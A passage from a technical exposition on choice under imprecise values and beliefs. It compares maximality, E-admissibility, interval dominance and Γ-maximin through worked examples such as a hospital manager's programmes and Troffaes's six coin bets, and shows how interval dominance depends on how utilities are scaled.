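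Sometimes U is given as a list of constraints, such as the student's statements about careers, and the extreme utilities have to be worked out. There may be very many of them. In *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*, Utkin and Augustin (2005) report that a set of probabilities over m states can have as many as m! extreme points, or 3,628,800 for ten states. To avoid listing the extreme utilities, one can solve a linear program (the minimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints) for each ordered pair of options, finding the smallest value of u(y) − u(x) over U. If that minimum is above zero, y dominates x. Troffaes counts n² − n such programs for a menu of n options.

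### Never empty, and smaller as values become definite

On a finite menu, maximality always permits at least one option. For any utility u in U, some option has the highest value under u. No other option dominates it, because none has a higher value under u.

Bradley's proof relies instead on the absence of cycles. Suppose the agent starts with any option and moves to another whenever that one dominates it. Each move raises the value under every utility in U, so the agent can never return to an option it has left, and on a finite menu it must stop at one that nothing dominates. This also shows that every rejected option is dominated by a permitted one, so the manager can always justify a rejection by pointing to a programme she has not rejected.

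With an infinite menu, however, the rule may permit nothing. If the options are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, each one is dominated by the next.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) distinguishes maximal elements, to which nothing is preferred, from greatest elements, which are at least as good as everything else. Requiring a greatest element is more demanding and could rule out every option, even on a small menu. If the menu is just f and g, neither is a greatest element, because the manager's values do not rank the two.

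As an agent's values become more definite, U loses members. If y beats x under every utility in U, it also does so throughout any subset of U, so x stays rejected and the permitted set cannot grow. With the weight on u₁ anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, the manager may choose f, g or h. If she decides that the weight is at least 0.5, f is always worth at least 0.5 and dominates the clinic (h), leaving f and g. If she raises the minimum to 0.55, f also dominates the ward (g), leaving only f.

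The weak version lacks this property. It rejects g when g′ is available and U contains u₁ and u₂. If the manager then decides that only the quality of care matters, U shrinks to u₂ alone, the two wards tie, and the weak version permits g again. Walley's version avoids this reversal because its first step does not depend on U.

The same reasoning in reverse shows that adding a utility to U never removes an option from the permitted set. A hospital board worried about a manager who cares only about patient numbers might add u₂ as a precaution. Under maximality, this permits her more programmes, still including the one that treats the most patients.

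### The case for the rule

Maximality depends only on the agent's preferences between pairs of options, so an observer who knows those preferences can apply it. Jansen and colleagues call it a "local" criterion because the comparison between two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. Each rejection also has a simple justification, a specific alternative that is better by every standard the agent accepts.

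Bradley proves that maximality is the least restrictive rule that respects dominance. A rule that never permits a dominated option permits only undominated ones, and maximality permits all of those. So anyone who accepts dominance must accept all of maximality's rejections, and can only argue for further ones. Bradley examines several stricter rules, including E-admissibility and Γ-maximin, and finds that each violates a principle he considers compelling. He therefore prefers maximality, but only as a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, since it also permits options such as the ten-heads bet with its extra penny.

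Maximality can leave many choices undecided. Anthony DiGiovanni proposes the rule for agents with imprecise beliefs. *A note against the maximality rule*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agent whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Suppose that a pause would otherwise increase the risk by the same amount. The expected benefit of pausing then ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 times that amount, so maximality permits both pausing and not pausing.

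### Options that no utility ranks first

Levi's main complaint is that maximality keeps options that are not best under any weighting of the agent's utility functions. Under any weighting of u₁ and u₂, either the screening programme or the ward is worth at least 0.5, which is more than the clinic's 0.4.

Levi presents the complaint with two versions of a bet. In the first, G₁ pays $55 if H₁ is true and loses $45 if H₂ is true, G₂ does the opposite, and R is to decline both. The agent's credal set contains every probability x for H₁ from 0 to 1. The expected gains are 100x − 45 for G₁ and 55 − 100x for G₂, so one of the two is always worth at least $5 and declining is never best. The second version lowers every payoff of G₁ and G₂ by $10, so both have a negative expected gain, and declining is best, when x is between 0.45 and 0.55. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, because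 no option has a higher expected gain than another at every x.

Levi also shows that maximality ignores how much better one option is than another, which is the information that counts against the clinic. Maximality permits exactly those options that come first in some complete ranking consistent with the agent's pairwise preferences. The manager's preferences leave all three programmes unranked, so they are consistent with ranking the clinic first, the screening programme second and the ward third. But no weighting of u₁ and u₂ produces that ranking.

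How serious this is depends on what the set of utilities represents. If the manager has a definite weighting that she has not yet discovered, the clinic is a mistake, because every weighting puts one of the other programmes above it. She can't defend it as a hedge, since averaging over her guesses about the weighting gives another weighting. If her values are themselves unsettled, though, no fact about them makes either the screening programme or the ward better than the clinic. Levi objects in this case too. He holds that just as a person should not judge a proposition true after ruling it out as a possibility, she should not treat an option as admissible if no permissible valuation makes it best.

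A cautious tie-break makes the problem worse. Walley allows an agent to choose the maximal option whose lowest expected value is highest. For the manager, the lowest values are 0 for the screening programme, 0 for the ward and 0.4 for the clinic, so this rule selects the clinic, the only one of the three that no weighting ranks first.

According to Levi, Walley defends maximality by arguing that the two rules agree when the menu contains all lotteries between its options, and that we can reasonably assume it does. For instance, the manager could toss a coin between the other two programmes, an option that is worth 0.5 under both utilities and dominates the clinic. Levi replies that such menus are the exception. If they were typical, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options, and the theory that infers preferences from such choices would have no data.

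Levi seems right that a coin toss is not always on the menu, since a hospital board may well refuse to fund a programme chosen that way. But this doesn't settle the matter in his favour. If the coin toss is available, maximality already rejects the clinic. If it isn't, Bradley asks why an option's failure on some larger menu should count against it on this one.

Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between maximality and E-admissibility. It permits a maximal option only if the utility functions in the set that favour it over its different rivals lie close together, within a tolerance the agent chooses. The clinic does at least as well as the screening programme when the weight on u₁ is at most 0.4, and at least as well as the ward when the weight is at least 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. If the clinic were worth 0.49 under both utilities, no weighting would rank it first either, but the gap would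 be only 0.02. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the weight, the manager could choose the clinic worth 0.49 but not the original one.

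## E-admissibility: permitting only what some utility ranks best

E-admissibility permits an option only if at least one utility in U ranks it best on the whole menu. For a menu A,

E(A) = {x in A : some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in A}.

Such a u is a witness for x, and the same u must rank x at least as high as every rival. To apply the rule, one can go through the utilities in U and collect the options that each ranks first. Decadt and colleagues define the rule this way for a credal set and require only that the set is non-empty, so it need not be convex. On a finite menu every utility ranks something first, so the rule always permits at least one option.

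Let U contain all weighted mixes of the hospital manager's two utilities, with weight w on u₁. The screening programme f is worth w, the ward g is worth 1 − w, and the clinic h is worth 0.4 throughout. Mixes with w at or above 0.5 rank the screening programme best, and those with w at or below 0.5 rank the ward best. No mix ranks the clinic best. But if the board takes the ward off the menu, every mix with w up to 0.4 ranks the clinic best, and if it takes the screening programme off instead, every mix with w from 0.6 upwards does. E-admissibility therefore permits the clinic against either rival alone but rejects it against both. Denœux remarks that E-admissibility defines a choice set directly, without first defining a preference relation.

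Every E-admissible option is also maximal. Suppose u is a witness for x. If some y dominated x, then u(y) would be greater than u(x), so u could not be a witness for x. The clinic example shows that a maximal option need not be E-admissible.

E-admissibility shares some of the problems that critics find in maximality. Bradley's ten-heads bet with its extra penny has a witness, the probability distribution on which the coin never lands heads. Ties also cause the same trouble as before, since u₂ is a witness for the ward g even when g′, the ward that also takes routine cases, is available.

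### The lottery behind each rejection

The coin toss between f and g dominates the clinic, and so does any lottery between them that gives f a probability q strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, since it is worth (q, 1 − q). As Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane point out in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, dominating lotteries exist for more than these particular numbers. They cite a theorem that David Pearce published in 1984 in a paper on game theory. Translated to utilities, it applies when the menu is finite and U consists of all weighted mixes of u₁, …, uₘ. If an option x has no witness, then some lottery over the other options is worth more than x under every utility in U.

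The proof turns the choice into a game. Ann picks an option y that E-admissibility permits, Bob picks a utility uⱼ from u₁, …, uₘ, and Bob pays Ann uⱼ(y) − uⱼ(x). If this amount is negative, Ann pays Bob. Both may randomise, in which case Ann plays a lottery over permitted options and Bob's probabilities act as the weights of a mix of the utilities.

Suppose Ann knows Bob's mix. Some option ranks first under that mix, so it is permitted, and it strictly beats x because x has no witness. Ann can therefore always win a positive amount. The most she can win varies continuously with Bob's weights, and the set of possible weights is closed and bounded, so this amount has a minimum ε, which is above zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, Ann can secure the same ε without knowing Bob's mix, by playing a single lottery. That lottery beats x by at least ε under every utility in U.

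In the clinic example, if Ann chooses f, she wins 0.6 when Bob picks u₁ and loses 0.4 when he picks u₂. If she chooses g, she loses 0.4 under u₁ and wins 0.6 under u₂. Tossing a fair coin to choose between f and g wins her 0.1 on average whatever Bob does, which is the most she can guarantee. The argument requires only that U is closed and convex. Schervish and colleagues prove the result under those conditions, with a lottery of only E-admissible options.

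Seidenfeld and colleagues compare an option that lacks a witness to a set of bets that loses money in every state, which was Bruno de Finetti's test for incoherent beliefs.

The comparison holds only if the lottery is available, so Bradley's question about larger menus is still open. Seidenfeld and colleagues answer with an axiom that if an agent would reject an option when all the lotteries are on the menu, it should also reject that option without them. Maximality violates this axiom in the clinic's case. But someone who thinks the clinic is a reasonable choice when the board forbids coin tosses will deny the axiom, so the axiom makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it.

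### Menus that contain every lottery

Maximality and E-admissibility agree when the menu consists of finitely many basic options and every lottery between them, and U is closed and convex. If an item on the menu has no witness, then by the argument above some lottery beats it under every utility. That lottery is on the menu, so maximality rejects the item too. Since maximality permits everything that E-admissibility permits, the two rules permit exactly the same items. This is Walley's theorem. Schervish and colleagues give a new proof and extend the theorem to the case where U is open instead of closed, provided that finitely many options generate the menu.

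When the manager's menu includes lotteries, both rules permit f, g and every lottery between them, and reject any option that gives the clinic a positive probability. The equal mix is the witness for the lotteries between f and g, because they all tie for best under it at 0.5.

However, a lottery between permitted options is not always permitted. If the clinic is improved so that it is worth (0.6, 0.6), then f, g and the clinic all have witnesses, but a coin toss between f and g is worth (0.5, 0.5), which is less than the clinic under every mix. A manager undecided between screening and the ward therefore has a reason not to toss a coin while the improved clinic is available. Jansen and colleagues prove that, in general, a lottery is permitted only if its options share a witness. A lottery over two options without witnesses has no witness either, because its value lies between theirs.

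Walley's theorem can fail if U is convex but neither closed nor open. The counterexample of Schervish and colleagues uses three states, which we can replace with three utilities that have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The options are

a = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), b = (1, 0, 0), c = (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2).

U contains the mixes with w₁ ≤ 1/3 and w₂ ≤ 2w₁, except those with w₂ = 2w₁ and w₁ ≤ 0.2. Since the weights add up to one, a is worth 0.2, b is worth w₁ and c is worth 0.2 + w₂ − 2w₁. If w₂ < 2w₁, c is worth less than a. If w₂ = 2w₁, c is worth 0.2, but b is worth more because w₁ > 0.2. So c has no witness in U.

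However, no lottery over a and b beats c throughout U. When w₁ is below 0.2, any lottery that gives b a positive chance is worth less than 0.2, while c's value gets arbitrarily close to 0.2 as w₂ approaches 2w₁. The only other lottery gives a for certain, and it ties with c when w₂ equals 2w₁. So maximality permits c even when the menu includes every lottery.

The missing witness is a single mix, with weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three options are worth 0.2. Adding it to U makes c E-admissible and changes none of maximality's verdicts. An analyst is unlikely to meet this case by accident, because the mixes of any finite list of utilities form a closed set. But it shows that E-admissibility can distinguish between utility sets that pairwise comparisons cannot.

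### Testing one option with a linear program

When U contains all the mixes of u₁, …, uₘ, nobody can go through its members one by one. To test an option x, we look for weights that satisfy

w₁ ≥ 0, …, wₘ ≥ 0, w₁ + … + wₘ = 1,

w₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + wₘ(uₘ(x) − uₘ(y)) ≥ 0 for every other option y.

Any solution is a witness for x. All the conditions are linear in the weights, so a standard linear programming solver can find a solution or show that none exists. In the clinic example there is no solution, because w would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. If the manager has decided, for example, that the number of patients gets a weight of at least 0.25, that can be added as another constraint.

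Utkin and Augustin run one such program for each option. A thousand options and ten utilities require a thousand programs, each with ten unknowns and 999 comparisons. Denœux suggests applying maximality first and testing only the options that survive. This is safe on a finite menu because each deleted option is dominated by one that survives. So no utility ranks a deleted option first, and we can also drop it from the list of rivals.

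The program gives more information if it is changed slightly to find the weights that maximize x's smallest lead over any rival. For the clinic, the best weight is 0.5 and the lead is −0.1. The program's dual finds the lottery with the largest guaranteed advantage over x, which for the clinic is the coin toss, with an advantage of 0.1. The user therefore gets a witness if x passes and a lottery that beats x if it fails. Under maximality, a better option justifies each rejection, and this lottery is the nearest equivalent for E-admissibility.

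If U is only the list u₁, …, uₘ, with no mixes, the test doesn't require a linear program. We only need to find the highest value in each column of the table, which takes about ten thousand comparisons for a thousand options and ten utilities. Testing for maximality may take close to ten million.

### Should U contain the averages?

Maximality permits the same options whether or not U contains mixes of u₁ and u₂, but E-admissibility permits the better clinic, worth (0.6, 0.6), only if U contains them. Neither u₁ nor u₂ ranks the clinic best, but the mixes with w between 0.4 and 0.6 do.

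The difference affects choices only on menus of three or more options. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that, with utility fixed, any two different sets of probabilities lead to different permitted options on some finite menu. In the manager's case, a menu of the kind they construct contains f, g and a clinic worth (0.5, 0.5). The clinic is at least as good as f when w is at most 0.5 and at least as good as g when w is at least 0.5, so the rule permits it exactly when the equal mix belongs to U. To test whether the mix with w = 0.25 belongs to U, we can offer f, a smaller ward worth (0, ⅓) and a clinic worth (0.25, 0.25).

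Levi argues for including the mixes because an agent who suspends judgement should leave every resolution of the conflict open. His argument relies on Harsanyi's theorem to identify the resolutions. Roughly, if a compromise is itself an expected utility and respects every preference between lotteries that u₁ and u₂ share, then it is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂. So the weighted averages are the resolutions that the manager has no grounds to exclude.

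The lottery argument gives another reason, which doesn't depend on how one thinks about suspended judgement. With only u₁ and u₂ in U, E-admissibility rejects the better clinic because neither utility ranks it best. Yet no lottery over f and g beats it under both utilities, since every such lottery has an expected utility of at most 0.5 under at least one of them. If the manager often faced this menu and picked f and g equally often, she would average 0.5 on each utility, when she could have had 0.6 on both by always picking the better clinic.

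### Two experts and the weather

Seidenfeld and colleagues' objection to convexity concerns beliefs. In their example, a patient may have an allergy. Treatment T₁ is worth 1 if she does not have it and 0 if she does, and T₂ is the opposite. T₃ is T₁ on a cloudy day and T₂ on a sunny one, with 0.01 subtracted from its value. One expert gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine 0.2. The other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both think the weather is unrelated to the allergy.

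| | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Second expert | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose T₃, which pays for irrelevant information. But T₃ is best under the equal mix, so it is E-admissible if the credal set is convex. Mixing the experts' probabilities makes the allergy and the weather correlated, although each expert considers them independent. Under the mix, the probability of the allergy is 0.5 overall and 0.56 on a sunny day. According to the lecture notes *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*, this conflict between convexity and independence was already explicit in Levi's early work on convex sets.

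The example has a fixed utility function, the condition under which Schervish and colleagues had earlier called convexity uncontroversial. The two papers have three authors in common. The example is persuasive if the set represents the opinions of two experts. It is less persuasive if the patient herself is undecided, because she may be unsure which expert is right, and sunshine would be some evidence for the one who expected it. Seidenfeld and colleagues also note that the oddity depends on treating T₃ as a single option. If the patient first has to decide whether to pay for the weather report, the rules that they and (they believe) Levi endorse for choices in stages forbid paying, whether or not the set is convex.

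Independence is a property of beliefs, so the objection applies to the manager's utilities only if they share some structure that averaging destroys. For example, if two utilities are each the product of a score for patient numbers and a score for quality, their average is usually not such a product. She would then have to decide whether she was committed to the product form or had used it only as a convenient way to write the utilities down.

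### Pairs of beliefs and utilities

The dispute is sharper when beliefs and values are both unsettled. Levi pairs every probability in a convex set with every utility in another convex set, which he calls the cross-product rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues start from any non-empty set of probability-utility pairs and permit an option if it is best under at least one pair. They call this "coherent choice", and Levi's E-admissibility is the special case in which the set is a product of two convex sets. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) also uses the name E-admissibility only for this special case.

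Suppose the discomfort of the operation now has a disutility of 2 instead of 1 for the patient with two advisers. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the surgeon and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the family doctor, so both advisers are against the operation. If she averages their probabilities and averages their values, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1, which exceeds the disutility. With the surgeon's probability and the family doctor's value, it is 4.5. The operation therefore has witnesses under the cross-product rule, even though both advisers reject it, but it has none if only the two original pairs are allowed.

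This challenges Levi's own argument for averaging, which was that it preserves unanimous preferences. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish made that objection in 1989. Levi (1999), in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, replied that the real disagreement is over how far judgements of belief and value can be separated. The advisers in the example agree for incompatible reasons, since the surgeon doubts that success is worth much and the family doctor doubts that it will happen. Their agreement is a coincidence if the patient forms her beliefs and her values separately, but she can't ignore it if each adviser's beliefs and values have to be taken together.

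None of this affects an agent if only its values are unsettled. The manager knows what each programme would do, so she has only one probability distribution to combine with her utilities. Every average of u₁ and u₂ keeps the preferences they share, so Levi's argument from unanimity works for her. An AI system whose designers are unsure both what it should value and what its actions will cause would be in the patient's position. Its designers would have to say whether each utility function goes with a particular probability distribution or can be combined with any of them.

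### Rules between E-admissibility and maximality

The rule of Jansen and colleagues allows the utilities that favour an option over its different rivals to differ by up to a set tolerance. If the tolerance is zero, a single utility must favour the option over every rival, so the rule is E-admissibility. The rule becomes maximality when the tolerance is large enough to cover all of U. Raising the tolerance never rules out an option that was already permitted.

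Jansen and colleagues explain the rule with a politician who consults a committee of experts. Different experts may support her action against different alternatives, but the rule limits how much their opinions may differ. This requires a larger computation, since the linear program has to find a separate set of weights for each alternative and keep all the sets close together.

Their worked example adds a larger clinic to the manager's menu of f, g and h. It is worth 0.6 under u₁ and about 0.314 under u₂, and the weight w on u₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Neither clinic has a witness. Both have a lowest value of 0.4, so Γ-maximin ranks them equal and above the other two programmes, but the intermediate rule separates them. The larger clinic is at least as good as f when w is at most 0.44 and at least as good as g when w is at least 0.53, a gap of about 0.09. The gap for the original clinic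 is 0.3, because it matches the larger clinic only at w = 0.3 and is at least as good as g only when w is at least 0.6. Jansen and colleagues sum the differences over both weights, which doubles these gaps, and find that a tolerance of 0.2 admits the larger clinic but not the original one.

They suggest that the larger clinic is therefore arguably preferable. It is, but weak dominance already rejects the original without the new rule, because the larger clinic is better at every weight in the range except 0.3, where the two tie. A better example would have two compromises that were each better under some of the weights.

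In the same paper, Jansen and colleagues measure the size of an E-admissible option's set of witnesses. The screening programme is best for weights from 0.5 to 0.8 and the ward for weights from 0.3 to 0.5, so their extents are 0.3 and 0.2, and Jansen and colleagues say one could argue for the screening programme on this basis. With three or more utilities the set of witnesses may be long and thin, so they add a second measure, based on the largest regular shape that fits inside the set. A manager who used either measure to choose between f and g would be treating equal stretches of weight as equally important, without any basis for this in her preferences.

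## Interval dominance and its dependence on how utilities are scaled

Interval dominance reduces each option to two numbers, its lowest and its highest value over U. Write low(x) for the smallest value that any utility in U gives x, and high(x) for the largest. The permitted options are

I(A) = {x in A : no y in A has low(y) > high(x)}.

So y can rule out x only if y at its worst is better than x at its best. Denœux also calls this relation "strong dominance". As with maximality, if U consists of all the weighted mixes of a few utilities, it is enough to check those few.

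Interval dominance can permit an option even when another available option is better under every utility function. The better-equipped screening programme f⁺ = (1.1, 0.1) is better than f = (1, 0) under both of the hospital manager's utilities. But the rule compares low(f⁺), which is 0.1 under u₂, with high(f), which is 1 under u₁, so it permits f even when f⁺ is available. Kikuti and colleagues make the same point with two bets, one of which has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, and conclude that the rule does not capture "true" dominance.

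*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) uses a comparison of this form to model people who do not compare options one state of the world at a time. Such a person can see that a bet paying between £5 and £6 is better than one paying between £1 and £4, but may overlook an advantage that is visible only in a state-by-state comparison. This may explain some human choices, but it gives the manager little reason to adopt the rule, since she can easily compare two programmes under u₁ and then under u₂.

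### Nesting and cost

Suppose interval dominance rejects x because low(y) > high(x). Then for every u in U,

u(y) ≥ low(y) > high(x) ≥ u(x),

so y dominates x and maximality rejects x as well. Every maximal option therefore survives interval dominance. Since every E-admissible option is maximal, the three permitted sets are nested, with E(A) inside M(A) and M(A) inside I(A). Troffaes proves the same chain for credal sets.

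Let a* be an option that Γ-maximin chooses, meaning one whose lowest value is at least as high as every other option's lowest value. If low(y) > high(x) for some y, then low(a*) > high(x) too, so we can apply interval dominance by comparing each option only with a*. Interval dominance never rejects a*, so it always permits at least one option on a finite menu.

Interval dominance takes little computation. Kikuti and colleagues solve n optimisation programs to find a* and at most n − 1 more to find the highest values of the other options. For a thousand options, that is at most 1,999 programs, compared with up to 999,000 for maximality. The saving applies to single choices, because in a decision tree the rule may permit a plan at the start and later reject one of its actions.

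Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter before applying the stricter rules. As with applying maximality before E-admissibility, this is safe because a* survives the filter and dominates every option that the filter deletes.

Whether the filter saves time depends on the algorithm that follows it. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, tested it with three algorithms for maximality on randomly generated decision problems. It sped up the one by Jansen, Augustin and Schollmeyer but not the other two. The paper's new algorithm, run without the filter, was the fastest in every scenario. Perhaps a good algorithm for maximality discards the weakest options early anyway.

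### Troffaes's six options

Troffaes compares the rules using six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. We can treat the payoffs for heads and tails as two utilities, u₁ and u₂, and the chance of heads as the weight w on u₁. U then contains every mix wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂ with w in that range. An option's value is linear in w, so its lowest and highest values are at w = 0.28 and w = 0.70. The last two columns of the table give the values after we add 10 to u₂.

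| Option | (u₁, u₂) | w = 0.28 | w = 0.70 | w = 0.28, u₂ + 10 | w = 0.70, u₂ + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1.12 | 2.80 | 8.32 | 5.80 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 2.88 | 1.20 | 10.08 | 4.20 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 2.28 | 2.70 | 9.48 | 5.70 |
| 4 | (0.5, 3) | 2.30 | 1.25 | 9.50 | 4.25 |
| 5 | (2.35, 2.35) | 2.35 | 2.35 | 9.55 | 5.35 |
| 6 | (4.1, −0.3) | 0.93 | 2.78 | 8.13 | 5.78 |

E-admissibility permits options 1, 2 and 3. Option 2 is best for weights up to 0.4, option 3 from 0.4 to two thirds, and option 1 above that.

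Maximality permits {1, 2, 3, 5}. Option 5 is better than option 3 when w is below 0.35, better than option 2 when w is above 0.4125, and better than option 1 when w is below 0.5875, so nothing dominates it. But it is not better than both 2 and 3 at any weight. Troffaes points out that a lottery with a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3 is worth 2.4 at every weight, which is better than option 5. Maximality rejects option 4 because option 5 is better at both ends of the range. It rejects option 6 because option 1 is better at both ends, though only by 0.02 when w = 0.70.

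Interval dominance permits {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. Option 5 has the highest minimum value, 2.35, and this rules out only option 4, which reaches at most 2.30. Option 6 is permitted because it reaches 2.78, even though option 1 beats it at every weight.

A tighter rule than interval dominance compares lowest values with lowest values and highest with highest. Denœux reviews a relation of this kind, "interval bound dominance", and gives an example in which it leaves one of four acts while interval dominance leaves all four. But the tighter rule can reject an option that E-admissibility permits. Among Troffaes's options, it rejects option 1 because option 2 has a higher lowest value (1.20 against 1.12) and a higher highest value (2.88 against 2.80), even though option 1 is the best on the menu for every weight above two thirds.

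### Adding 10 to one utility

Adding a constant to a utility function does not change the preferences it represents, so we may add 10 to every option's value under u₂. The mix with weight w then gives every option 10(1 − w) more than before, which is 7.2 when w = 0.28 and 3 when w = 0.70. Each mix therefore ranks the six options as it did before. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defines preferences from a set of utilities using only comparisons within each utility, so those preferences also stay the same.

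E-admissibility and maximality also compare options under one utility at a time, so their verdicts do not change. Option 5, for example, still beats option 4 by 0.05 at one end and by 1.10 at the other. Interval dominance, however, now permits all six options. The highest minimum is 5.80, for option 1, and the lowest maximum is 8.13, for option 6, so no option's range lies wholly above another's.

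A different change of zero point, subtracting 4 from the original u₁ and leaving u₂ unchanged, makes the rule reject option 6. Option 1 is then worth 0 at every weight, while option 6 is worth between −0.19 and −0.02. But option 4, which the rule rejected on the original scale, now reaches 1.18 and survives, because no option has a lowest value above 0.

No scale makes interval dominance reject both option 4 and option 6. Whatever the scale, a* must dominate every option the rule rejects, but only option 5 dominates option 4 and only option 1 dominates option 6. Maximality rejects both, so no choice of scale makes the two rules agree on this menu.

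### The general result

Let U be a finite set {u₁, …, uₘ} with at least two members, and let the menu be finite. A rescaling replaces each uⱼ with aⱼuⱼ + bⱼ, where aⱼ is positive and both aⱼ and bⱼ may differ between utilities.

Suppose y dominates x. Subtracting uⱼ(x) from each uⱼ makes x worth 0 under every utility and y worth uⱼ(y) − uⱼ(x), which is positive. Since U is finite, the smallest of these differences is also positive. So low(y) > 0 = high(x), and interval dominance rejects x.

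Replacing u₂ with u₂ + B while keeping u₁ fixed makes interval dominance reject nothing if the constant B is large enough. Each option's lowest value is at most its value under u₁, and its highest value is at least its value under u₂ + B. So if B is at least the largest value of u₁ on the menu minus the smallest value of u₂ on the menu, no option's lowest value exceeds another's highest value.

It follows that an option is maximal exactly when interval dominance permits it under every rescaling. If x is maximal, it remains maximal after any rescaling, because dominance doesn't depend on the scale. Interval dominance permits every maximal option, so it permits x under every rescaling. If x is not maximal, some y dominates it, and the first construction gives a rescaling under which interval dominance rejects x.

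The proof extends to an infinite U. The advantage of y over x may then get arbitrarily close to zero, so we also divide each utility by u(y) − u(x), which makes y worth 1 and x worth 0. If U contains the mixes of a finite list of utilities, we can rescale the listed utilities and mix them again, but changing a utility's unit changes the weights. In Troffaes's example, multiplying u₂ by ten changes the range of weights from between 0.28 and 0.70 to between roughly 0.80 and 0.96.

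A bad scale can make interval dominance keep more inferior options, but it never makes the rule reject a maximal one. Whatever the scale, each option the rule rejects has a rival that beats it under every utility function. Applying maximality to the remaining options therefore gives the right answer on any scale. A user who stops at interval dominance, however, may be left with the whole menu if the scale is poor.

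The problem is worse for rules that pick a single option by its lowest value, since the scale can determine which option they pick. On the manager's original scale, Γ-maximin chooses the clinic, whose lowest value is 0.4. Adding 10 to either utility function leaves her preferences unchanged but changes the choice. With 10 added to u₂, Γ-maximin chooses the screening programme, which then has the highest lowest value, at 1. With 10 added to u₁ instead, it chooses the ward.

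Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis, where people rate options on several attributes and weight the ratings, have found the same problem. *Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models* (Punkka and Salo, 2014) shows that when preferences are incomplete, many widely used decision rules depend on how the analyst normalises the value function, even though the choice of normalisation expresses no preference. *Rank-based information in multiattribute decision and efficiency analysis* (Punkka, 2012) gives conditions under which an analyst can always find a normalisation that favours one undominated option over another.

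Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) warn in *Preference Programming* that when a group has to decide, opportunistic members may insist on whichever decision rule supports their favourite. They recommend that groups agree in advance on principles for applying the rules. Groups should also agree on the scale in advance, because a member of the hospital board who set the zero points could make Γ-maximin select any of the three programmes without changing the rule.

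Punkka and Salo propose replacing each option's range of values with its range of ranks. In Troffaes's example, option 5 ranks between second and fourth, option 6 between second and sixth, and option 4 between third and sixth. These ranks are the same on every scale. The options that can come first are exactly the E-admissible ones. But a range of ranks doesn't show whether an option is dominated. Options 2 and 6 can both come sixth, but only option 6 is beaten by another option at every weight.

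### Why credal sets avoid the problem

Troffaes's original example has one utility function and a set of probabilities. If we replace the utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, the expected utility V(x) of every option becomes aV(x) + b under every probability in the set. The lowest and highest values all change in the same way, so low(y) > high(x) exactly when a·low(y) + b > a·high(x) + b. The choice of zero and unit therefore does not affect interval dominance. With several utility functions, each has its own a and b.

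For the bettor, adding 10 to the second column means that she receives 10 extra units of utility whenever the coin lands tails, whichever bet she chose. This too makes interval dominance permit all six options, which is odd, since the bonus does not depend on her choice. The bonus makes no difference under maximality, because it cancels when we subtract the value of one bet from that of another. So interval dominance has a defect even in its original setting. But whether she receives the bonus is a fact about the bet that she can find out, whereas the manager has no corresponding fact that settles the zero of u₂.

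This requires Troffaes's fixed utility scale to be the same in every state. Otherwise an analyst could add 10 to the utility of every outcome after tails, and the bettor would face the same problem as the manager.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, let both probabilities and utilities vary and take each act's lowest and highest expected utility over all probability-utility pairs. They admit only utility functions with minimum 0 and maximum 1, so that the same preferences are not compared on different scales. With a convention like this, interval dominance gives a definite result, but that result depends on the convention as well as on the agent's preferences.

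## Ways of putting several utilities on one scale

Putting two utilities on one scale requires choosing units and zero points. The units determine how large a gain under u₂ matches a gain of 1 under u₁, and the zero points determine which value under u₂ counts as the same level as 0 under u₁. Some rules require both choices, some only the units, and some neither.

### What each rule needs

If U is just a list of utilities, maximality and E-admissibility need no common scale, because they only compare options within one utility.

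The same is true if U contains all the weighted mixes, although the mixes themselves change. If each uⱼ becomes aⱼuⱼ + bⱼ, with aⱼ positive, the mix with weights w₁, …, wₘ becomes

w₁a₁u₁ + … + wₘaₘuₘ + a constant.

Let S be the sum w₁a₁ + … + wₘaₘ, which is positive. Dropping the constant and dividing by S does not change how the mix ranks options, and it leaves the mix of the original utilities with weights wⱼaⱼ/S. Conversely, the original mix with weights v₁, …, vₘ ranks options the same way as the rescaled mix with weights proportional to vⱼ/aⱼ. Rescaling therefore changes which weights give each ranking, but not the set of rankings that the mixes can give. If the hospital manager multiplies u₂ by ten, for example, the screening programme f and the ward g tie at w = 10/11 instead of w = 1/2, and E-admissibility still permits both.

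Once an analyst restricts the weights, rescaling a utility is no longer harmless, because it can change the E-admissible set. In Troffaes's example with six options, the weight w on u₁ lies between 0.28 and 0.70. If the analyst multiplies u₂ by ten and keeps that range, option 2 is worth 28.8 at one end and 12 at the other, while the next best, option 4, is worth 21.74 and 9.35. Values are linear in w, so option 2 is also best at every weight in between, and the E-admissible set shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {2}. Keeping the range after rescaling is equivalent to moving it to between about 0.04 and 0.19 in the old units, where option 2 is best for every weight below 0.4.

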